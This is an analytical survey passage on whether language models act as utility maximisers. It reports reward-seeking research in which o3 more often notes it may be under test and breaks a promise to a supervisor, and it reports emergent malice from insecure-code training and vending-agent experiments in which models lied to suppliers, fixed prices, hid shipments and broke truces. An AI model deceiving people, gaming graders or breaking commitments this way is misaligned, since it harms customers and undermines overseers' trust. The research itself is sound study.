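Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI examined this in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026). They studied o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, using snapshots from reinforcement learning that preceded any safety training. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training had included no alignment tasks. It also wrote more about rewards, hidden checks and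 monitors, in these tests and in ordinary engineering tasks. But in one test the researchers followed closely, it misbehaved about as often at the end of this training as at the beginning, so a model can evidently mention its grader more without the grader having more effect on its behaviour.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same snapshot on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished at all costs. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later found that they couldn't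 finish a coding task without it.

A late snapshot of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A model with a fixed habit of finishing its tasks would have broken the promise about equally often in both conditions.

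The grader's influence also increased in tests on harmless matters, such as which quotation marks to use in code. When the documents gave users and OpenAI's leaders opposing preferences on the same matters, the results changed much less over training, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everybody. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to please users, graders or OpenAI's leaders. They then applied the method to short programming tasks and correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

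This is the best evidence so far against Turner's expectation, but it doesn't show the reward optimiser he described. The o3 snapshots chose between ways of handling a task but did not tamper with their reward. Turner points to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The measurements also don't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and they come from o3 before its safety training, not from the model OpenAI released.

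Cheating alone does not show that a model seeks reward either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about reward. One critic accepts the results on o3 but thinks the faults of coding models in everyday use are more like reflexes, because they persist after a user says he dislikes them, whereas a model flexibly pursuing his approval would stop. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls current misalignment "still somewhat incoherent", though increasingly similar to an effort to do well in training and evaluations.

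A thorough reward-seeker would be close to an expected-utility maximiser, with the grader's approval as its utility. Unlike the paperclip machine, it would get its goal from the company's grading, and that goal might not extend beyond the current task. We also could not use the theory to predict what it would do where nobody was grading it.

### Predicting text and playing characters

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from the earlier stage of training. The network reads part of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next word (or piece of a word). Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that follows. The penalty is 1.61 if that probability was 0.2, and 0.69 if it was 0.5. An algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty. The documents already exist, so the network can't do better by changing what comes next,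 and nothing at this stage rewards it for acquiring resources or staying switched on.

A model trained to predict text has to predict people who want things. In one example, a model continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model has David write a lukewarm reference. To do this, the model must represent David's ambition, but does not share it. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators, distinct from the characters they simulate, and in 2023 Murray Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles.

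*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this into an account of AI assistants, in which networks learn to simulate many characters from text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict how training on an answer will change a model, we should ask what sort of character would give that answer.

The account explains a result that surprised many researchers. Models trained to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. The explanation is that somebody who secretly plants security holes is probably malicious in other ways too. If the requests in training explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader malice doesn't appear, because a helpful character would also write insecure code when asked. The code is essentially the same in both cases, so a theory based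 only on which outputs training strengthened would not predict the difference. The maximiser model doesn't predict it either, because it takes the utility function as given and doesn't explain how training changes it.

Some evidence from inside the networks fits as well. In its work on the "Assistant Axis", Anthropic compared how three models represent different characters. In all three, the representations varied most by how much the character resembled an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end and ghosts and hermits at the other. Marks and colleagues report that this dimension already exists before the later training. They also mention a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to think of a utility function that this statement would serve, but a model might produce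 it by imitating the people in stories.

A model playing a character can still pursue goals, since the character may be ambitious or even a maximiser. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about its secret goal, it continued with "making paperclips", probably because its training text included stories about such AIs. But the persona account implies that a model's aims may change with the character, whereas a maximiser keeps the same utility function in every conversation.

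The persona account does not easily explain some of the other evidence. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for a villainous character in o3's reasoning when it misbehaved and found none. The account would fit any behaviour if we could invent a character afterwards, for example by saying that o3 was playing an anxious student who wants good marks, just as Shah could find a utility function to fit a twitching robot. Marks and colleagues also note that networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without any character. They expect more reinforcement learning to create more opportunities for this, although they had not noticed their account's predictions getting worse during 2025, when companies greatly expanded such training.

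### Bounded services and long tasks

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI would be a single agent. He expected it to arrive as a growing collection of services, such as translation, design, programming and the development of new services. Each would do a limited job with limited time and resources. Together they could do everything people want from a superintelligence, but the collection, like an economy, would not have a utility function of its own.

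Critics replied that long tasks require agents. Suppose a project has 50 steps and a service completes each correctly 98% of the time. If failures are independent, the whole project succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. A system that notices each failure and tries once more raises this to 0.9996⁵⁰ ≈ 0.98. To notice a failure, the system has to compare the result with what the project needs, and a good system will also change its plan when a step proves impossible. Customers will pay for these abilities, so companies have a strong incentive to train systems that have them.

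The coding agents of 2026 support part of each view. A company typically runs one general model inside a program that gives it an instruction, then repeatedly carries out the commands it chooses and returns the results until the job is finished or the budget runs out. This involves pursuing a goal over many steps, as the critics said, but the jobs are mostly bounded and assigned by somebody else, as Drexler expected. He put less weight on the possibility that a single model would perform nearly all the services, so that a tendency acquired in training could appear in every one of them.

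A skilled agent can complete a long task without having a goal that outlasts it. For example, it can spend a day repairing a program and have no preference about what happens to the program next year. Since the agent's instructions change from job to job, the aim most likely to persist is one that helped in all of its training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that satisfying the grader is such an aim, because it earns a high score in almost any training environment. They expect models to rely on it more as companies expand reinforcement learning.

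## From 2025: experiments on whether language models have utility functions

We cannot tell from a language model's training what it values, or whether it values anything. One way to investigate is to have the model choose between outcomes thousands of times and check whether a utility function fits its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 models in *Utility Engineering*. They concluded that utility maximisation shapes what the models write, and that AIs are acquiring goals and values of their own. Later researchers have also found that utility functions fit such answers well, but several of them dispute the conclusion.

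### Fitting numbers to answers

For a paper released in February 2025, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of events, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. (Later studies that reuse the list count 510.) The researchers showed a model two descriptions at a time and asked which event it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked each question 20 times, ten in each order, to cancel out any tendency to favour the first option.

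Models do not always give the same answer, so the researchers used a method that allows for wavering, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. We can picture the model drawing a new utility for both outcomes each time, from bell curves with those averages and spreads, and choosing the higher. The probability that it chooses A is then

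P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB)/√(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose A has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and B has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The square root is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the probability is Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79, and the model should choose A in about 16 trials out of 20.

A program adjusts the averages and spreads until these probabilities match the model's answers as closely as possible. The researchers fitted 1,000 such numbers to 8,965 pairs, then used them to predict the model's choices on other pairs. The predictions matched GPT-4o's usual choice 92% of the time. When the researchers repeated this with a program that answered at random, the figure was 50.3%. Mazeika and colleagues fixed the outcomes in advance, and a system without consistent preferences fails their test. Their result is therefore more informative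 than a utility function for Shah's twitching robot, because that kind of function can be made to fit any behaviour.

The fit was better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Circular preferences like those of Maurice, the traveller, were also rarer in these models. In the largest models, they appeared in fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes, compared with about 25% if each choice were made by coin toss.

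Mazeika and colleagues call preferences "coherent" if they are complete and transitive, which leaves out the other two axioms. Their evidence for completeness is that larger models answer more decisively. This evidence is weak because the models had no way to answer that they could not compare the options. Mina, who could not compare her two job offers, would also have to answer "A" or "B", and if she picked the Lisbon job every time, she would appear to have a strong preference.

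### Gambles, plans and open questions

To test expected utility directly, the researchers added lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a fitted utility of 0.6 and $0 has −0.2, the lottery's expected utility is 0.2. If the utility fitted to the model's choices about the lottery is 0.5, the error is 0.3. The average error fell sharply as models became more capable. It also fell with capability when the prompt described an uncertain event, such as an election, and left the model to judge the probabilities.

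This is stronger evidence for the maximiser model than the fit alone, because the two figures need not agree. Von Neumann and Morgenstern inferred the spacing of utilities from choices between gambles. Thurstone's method places two outcomes close together if the model often switches between them. For a perfect maximiser that never switched, it would recover the ranking of the outcomes but not their spacing. The two methods give more similar results in more capable models.

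Another test examined whether models value things as means to an end. In one example, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and a 20% chance if he doesn't, and otherwise he burns out. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. More capable models came closer to this pattern. When the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the pattern largely disappeared.

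The results on time fit the model less well. GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and other sums later followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. Suppose money due in *n* months is worth its amount divided by 1 + 0.2n. An agent with this curve prefers $1,000 today to $1,100 in a month, which is worth only about $917. It also prefers $1,100 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because these are worth about $306 and $294. If it still uses the same curve a year later, it will take the $1,000 instead. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the curve as a sign that models care about the distant future, but it also suggests that the models' preferences may not stay consistent over time.

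Finally, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. A random choice among ten paintings would match it 10% of the time. Critics replied that this shows only that two ways of asking about preferences give similar results. The scenarios were hypothetical, and the model had no opportunity to act on its answers.

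### What a life is worth, and where the question appears

The most widely discussed findings concern the value of different lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a · ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives, then calculated how many lives in one country matched one life in another. GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that Pakistani lives were worth more than Chinese lives, which were worth more than American ones. They also implied that GPT-4o's own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. The researchers note that a model may deny such rankings when asked about them directly.

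The logarithm makes these exchange rates sensitive to small changes in utility, so the direction of such a bias is easier to establish than its size. Suppose *a* is 0.5 for both countries and *b* is 1.15 higher for Japan. One Japanese life matches N American lives when 0.5 · ln N = 1.15, which gives N ≈ 10. If the gap in *b* were 0.8, N would be about 5.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities hardly changed when the questions were translated, contained typing errors or followed long software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task. They had five models choose between 50 outcomes, both when asked directly and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

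The rankings were broadly similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between two contexts, where 1 means an identical order. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For six of seven world regions, preventing one death there ranked below preventing AI self-modification in Claude Sonnet 4.6's school essays. The same was true for two regions in its video scripts and for none in the other contexts.

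Trhlik and colleagues also gave "no change" a utility of 0 and calculated the ratio of utilities for every pair of outcomes. For the median pair, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. This probably exaggerates the effect of context, because random error alone would separate the largest of five estimates from the smallest. Comparing the contexts two at a time gives a typical factor of 1.55. These ratios are also a different measure from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rates, which count lives.

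A maximiser with one fixed utility function would not value a life differently because it was writing for Reddit. Treating "a Reddit post that favours A" and "an essay that favours A" as different outcomes would remove the inconsistency, but the same method would excuse Maurice's circular preferences. A more natural explanation is that the model writes what it expects a schoolchild or a Reddit user to write, as the persona account would suggest. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants.

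*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predict the preferences of open-weight models better than one does, which supports the idea that a single ranking is too simple. A system with several rankings is more like Wentworth's committee than a single maximiser.

### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

A fixed list of choices may be too easy a test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) asked whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved A to B. They call a model's values coherent if they fit together in this way from one choice to the next, so that we can predict the model's choices when the options change.

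They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a ladder by writing three worse and three better versions that varied one feature. If the original said that a town's hospital gives adequate care, for example, the worse versions might describe poor, bad and dangerous care, and the better ones good, excellent and outstanding care. People revised faulty ladders, and GPT-5.5 checked that the steps were in the right order. This left 100 ladders.

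The researchers compared each of a ladder's seven steps with 30 other statements and asked each question 20 times, so each ladder required 7 × 30 × 20 = 4,200 answers. For each ladder and comparison statement, they recorded the share of answers in which the model chose the ladder's statement at each step. The resulting sequence of seven shares passed if the share never fell from one step to the next. For example, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% passes, but the sequence would fail if the fifth figure were 48%. Each model produced 3,000 such sequences.

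| Model | Sequences passed, reasoning off | Sequences passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The models did much better when they could reason before answering, but the mid-sized Mini beat the full-size GPT-5.4 in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored above 60%. These results count against Mazeika and colleagues' claim that consistency grows with capability. GLM-4.5 did worse with reasoning on, falling from 79.5% to 70.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result, 80.1%.

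When GPT-5.4 compared two steps of the same ladder without reasoning, it chose the better one 99% of the time, so the models had not simply misunderstood the ladders. GPT-5.4's choices became less orderly when it compared those steps with something else.

Still, the test is so strict that it may understate consistency. A model fails if it chooses the ladder's statement 19 times out of 20 at one step and 18 times at the next, although it clearly prefers that statement both times. Chance could also produce many small dips. If the true probability of choosing the statement rose from 50% to 55%, two sets of 20 independent answers would show a fall about a third of the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this noise with a setting that makes models give their most likely answer, so unintended effects of wording may account for more of the dips.

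Their looser measures give more favourable results. The seven figures usually lay close to a curve that only rises or only falls, with an average fit of 0.93 out of 1. In 77% of the sequences, the model's choices followed the steps to a statistically reliable degree. A formula also predicted choices on new pairs much better when it used the real steps than when it used shuffled ones. The models therefore respond to improvements, though less regularly than a fixed utility function would imply.

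A model can also pass without responding to the steps. If it always prefers saving a life to having a better hospital, its seven figures are all 0%, so they never fall. Those preferences are reasonable, but counting them as a pass favours models that answer very decisively. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate but the smallest share of sequences with a reliable trend, 58%. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from firmer answers rather than better-organised values.

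Ajayi and colleagues also found more failures on questions about religion and personal freedom than on questions about life and the survival of species. They suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. This is plausible, but the evidence is one ladder about religion, three about freedom and four about life and species.

### Rewards that do not improve the work

If a model really wants an outcome, it should try harder when success would bring that outcome about. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utilities to each model's choices among religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94%.

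The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model wrote one piece for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low. Three other models judged which piece was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

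The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A larger gap in utility didn't improve the result, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote essays. Even with the prospect of saving 1,000 people, the models did not produce better work than in a competition with no outcome attached.

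The models were not doing their best, even for the outcomes they said they preferred. When Zhou and Ackerman added a plea about the importance of the competition, the resulting piece won 77% of the time against one written without the plea. A defender of the maximiser model might reply that both outcomes were worth having. Suppose extra effort has no downside for the model and raises its chance of winning from 20% to 30%. If one prize has a utility of 10 and the other 2, the effort adds 1 or 0.2 to its expected utility, so a maximiser would do its best in both cases. That reply does not explain why the models wrote less well than they could.

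The promises did have some effect on the models. Pieces written when winning would fund something harmful lost about 60% of the time to pieces written with no cause mentioned. Companies had probably trained the models to avoid these harmful causes, so the effect may be a learned response to harm that has little to do with the fitted utilities. The models could also have treated the sponsor as fictional, though then the harmful causes should have made no difference either. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time, because of the cost.

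Other studies show that preferences do influence some behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models persist for different lengths of time in a task that earns a donation, depending on who receives it. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of effect and did not find it, so the gap between preferences and effort may not be universal.

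In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models choose between tasks and then do them. Models chose shorter tasks for tedious work, such as alphabetising words, than for creative work. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more consistent in more capable models, which agrees with Mazeika and colleagues but not with Ajayi and colleagues.

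These results are compatible if a model's preferences affect which task it picks and what it recommends, but seldom how well it does the task. A person can be like this, always asking for the shorter shift but working equally hard on long and short ones. An expected-utility maximiser would work harder for outcomes it preferred, unless it disvalued the extra effort more than it valued the result, because it would treat choosing, advising and working as ways to get what it values and would use whichever was available.

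### Economists' tests

Economists have long tested people's consistency by watching how they spend a budget. Suppose a shopper has £10. When apples cost £1 and loaves £2, she buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. When the prices are reversed, she buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each time the other basket would have cost £8, so each choice implies that she prefers the basket she bought. If she always prefers more food to less, no utility function fits both choices. In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (2023), Yiting Chen and colleagues gave a GPT model budgeting decisions and found that it largely avoided such contradictions. Mazeika and colleagues presented their work as a broader test, because the earlier experiments covered only a few narrow kinds of choice.

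Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested the four axioms separately in *Sparks of Rationality*. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often than models that didn't. The researchers then studied one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in more detail. When offered a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it nearly always took the option with the higher average payout. Such a model would turn down a certain $5 for a 10% chance of $100, because the gamble is worth $10 on average.

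Rationality doesn't require this choice because, as Bernoulli recognised, someone who values each extra dollar less than the last may reasonably take the $5. The model behaved as if utility were equal to money, which is the rule textbook exercises use. Its reasoning may well contain a real calculation of expected value, but the prompt supplies the numbers, so we learn little from the calculation about what the model itself values.

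The model also departed from the theory by almost always preferring a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. An expected-utility maximiser would do this only if it thought the unknown odds were worse than even. An instruction to show mild fear made the model refuse every gamble, while an instruction to show anger led it to accept some that were worth less on average than the sure sum. Reasoning thus made the model's choices more consistent but did not give it a stable attitude to risk.

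Shopping decisions are a more familiar case. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. In the theory they tested, a product's value is

u = αQ · quality − αP · price

where the weights αQ and αP depend on the situation. Suppose a plain jam has a quality of 40 and costs £3, and a fancy one has a quality of 70 and costs £8. With weights of 1 and 5, the plain jam scores 25 and the fancy one 30, so the shopper buys the fancy one. If the weight on price rises to 7, the scores are 19 and 14, and she buys the plain one.

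The average model chose the expensive product more than twice as often when the prompt suggested pleasure, for example by calling the purchase a treat, as when it suggested a practical need. People shift in the same direction. According to the theory, this is because they care more about quality and less about price when they buy for pleasure. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes, so the models reached similar choices in a different way. Larger models and models that reasoned were not reliably less sensitive to the wording.

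Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the choices as consistent with utility maximisation. Models bought the expensive product less often when its price rose and more often when its quality improved, whatever the prompt suggested. The choices were consistent within each situation, but the weights changed between situations. Those changes may be sensible, since a good shopping assistant should recommend better jam to someone who says she is treating herself. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models may be inferring what the user wants. In that case, the utility function that fits the choices describes the customer's preferences as the model infers them.

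### Whose utility function is it?

The same problem affects the larger experiments. Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B imitate American politicians and fitted a utility function to each imitation. They also trained a smaller Llama model to answer as a simulated assembly of citizens would, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73% to 91%. One network can therefore produce the orderly preferences of many people, so a good fit doesn't show whether the answers express anything more than a character the model is imitating.

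Consistency might also come from knowledge of what people prefer. A model trained on billions of sentences can predict that most people would rather cure a disease than receive a mug, without sharing that preference. More capable models would predict such preferences better, so their fitted utilities would become more consistent even if the models had no preferences of their own. This explanation works less well for the preferences that Wang and colleagues found, such as avoiding tedious work, many of which the training objectives do not explain.

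Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas called linear probes to estimate an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity. The probes did hardly better than chance on a model with 1 billion parameters, but nearly as well as the fitted utilities on one with 70 billion. The larger network therefore represents something like the value of each outcome. It would also need such a representation to predict how people answer, so the probes are only weak evidence that the representation acts as a goal. Showing that it does would require changing the representation and checking whether the model then pursued different results in tasks where its actions had consequences.

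Mazeika and colleagues asked models to rank futures in which their own preferences had reversed. The more capable a model was, the lower it ranked reversals of its strongest preferences, as Omohundro's argument about protecting goals would suggest. More capable models also tended to give lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, which his argument about resources would not suggest. The researchers say that neither these rankings nor their other results on the subject show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

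A biased ranking can do harm even if the model doesn't pursue it as a goal. If a charity had GPT-4o compare thousands of pairs of applications and funded the winners, the model's unequal weighting of lives could affect who got help. The fitted utilities would be a useful warning, provided the charity measured them with the prompt it intended to use. They would be much less useful for predicting whether the same model, working alone on a long task, would try to stop somebody from switching it off.

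## From 2025: AI agents in markets, and whether competition makes maximisers

Companies could still build AI systems that act like expected-utility maximisers, even if researchers borrowed that model from economics. They are building agents to trade, bargain and run businesses, and they have reason to keep the ones that earn the most. Parkes and Wellman had already suggested that economists' theories might fit machines better than people. Since 2025, researchers have tested the idea by putting language models in charge of shops.

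### The selection argument

Dan Hendrycks set out the argument from competition early and in detail in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and assumes nothing about how AIs work inside. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI agents differ in their goals and abilities. Developers adapt old models into new ones and imitate their rivals' successes, and customers choose some agents over others. Traits that help an agent spread should therefore become more common, whether or not anybody wants them to.

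Hendrycks then describes those traits. Being useful helps an agent spread, but so does only seeming useful. Agents that are hard to switch off last longer. An agent with money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to rely on it further. Weak scruples also help, because an agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it. He concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

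Suppose 10% of sales agents deceive customers. They earn more, so their number grows by 20% a year while the number of honest agents stays the same. The ratio of deceivers to honest agents starts at 1 to 9 and rises by a factor of 1.2 each year, so deceivers are in the majority after 13 years. But if regulators withdraw a quarter of the deceivers every year, the factor becomes 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 and the deceivers gradually disappear. Hendrycks recommends regulation and limits on what agents may do, though he fears that competition will erode them. His conclusion therefore depends on whether deception earns more and on what people do about it.

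Competition could favour these traits without producing maximisers because, like training by reward, it can favour habits as well as calculation. Hendrycks says that AIs "need not intend to maximize their fitness" to behave as though they did. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. But the fluke can't find another way to reach a host if the grazing animals leave. Competition in a market that keeps changing would favour agents that can work out what is profitable, and these would be closer to expected-utility maximisers.

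The argument also does not establish what such an agent would maximise. A buyer wants an agent that increases the buyer's profit, but the agent that spreads best may be one that flatters the buyer and is hard to remove. Hendrycks also uses the word "selfish" broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. A combine harvester that replaced farm workers would also meet this standard, so finding selfish AIs would not show that they had goals of their own.

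### A shop that gave its profits away

In spring 2025 Anthropic let a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claudius chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius was instructed to "generate profits" and was warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

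Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes, a craze among the staff, for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, it announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

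Claudius made some of these losses because it often quoted prices without checking its costs. That doesn't explain why it brought back discounts after agreeing that they made little sense. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too ready to please. Developers had shaped Claude for people who wanted a helpful assistant, and such people don't usually reward hard bargaining. If Anthropic was right, the discounts resulted from this selection, which Hendrycks's argument allows for but doesn't emphasise.

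Anthropic's later *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better search tools, in which Claudius could see what each item had cost. Claudius also got an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. They also nearly agreed to a contract for onions at a fixed future price, a type of contract that American law has banned since 1958.

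Most of the loss-making weeks nevertheless disappeared. One of the changes that helped most was a rule that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic compared this to bureaucracy, and it is closer to Herbert Simon's picture of limited minds that depend on procedures than to a maximiser. Anthropic thought the models still made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

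Later reports differ on how good such agents have become. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026), Lukas Petersson says he doubts humans could do much better with the office machine, though as a co-founder of Andon Labs he has an interest in saying so. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a reporter's account of a larger Andon Labs shop that had no customers and was losing money fast. It also reports that Wall Street Journal reporters had talked an earlier vending agent into giving away all its stock.

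### A simulated year of trading

Simulations let researchers test many models on the same business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, partly because many catastrophe scenarios require an AI to acquire capital. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs in which it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" loop, and it rarely recovered. These failures did not cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up.

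In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can running a vending business. Its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In the competitive version, Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another.

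The table combines average balances from the single-player version with conduct from across Andon Labs' tests. The details for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Inc., those on Opus 5's conduct from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, and those for the last three models from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The entry on GPT-5.6 Sol's conduct relies on a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes.

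| Model | Final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Fixed prices, lied to suppliers and customers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, broke 11 truces |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misstated agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments |
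| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |

The best result by September 2026 was GPT-6 Astra's $15,515, about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would reach. Astra may still have been trying to make as much money as possible, just as a weak chess player still tries to win. Claudius is better evidence against the maximiser model, because it turned down gains that customers had pointed out to it.

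The models were instructed to make money, but they were not instructed to lie or form cartels. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Futurism reports that the model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied doing so. Opus 5 noted that fixing prices might break American competition law, but proposed minimum prices anyway.

The selection argument would be much stronger if such conduct reliably made more money, but the results are mixed. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with honest tactics, although Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. This account comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relies on a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing Andon Labs' results. A month later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported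 that Opus 4.8 had largely stopped using deception and also earned less. Neither comparison isolates the effect of honesty, because the models differ in many other ways. A better test would run one model with and without a strict rule against lying and compare the balances.

The improvement did not last. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. But Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, the model called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before pursuing it as "market stabilization".

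That remark suggests that the model suspected its suppliers were not real. A model may treat a simulated market as a game, and people who bluff at poker don't necessarily cheat their customers. In a test with real money, Andon Labs had three newer models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, so a model that spent nothing would have beaten it. But 77 hours is a very short time for any new business to make a profit.

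### Bargains and prices

A maximiser wouldn't always break an agreement. In the July 2026 Arena run, the agents all paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two rivals to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

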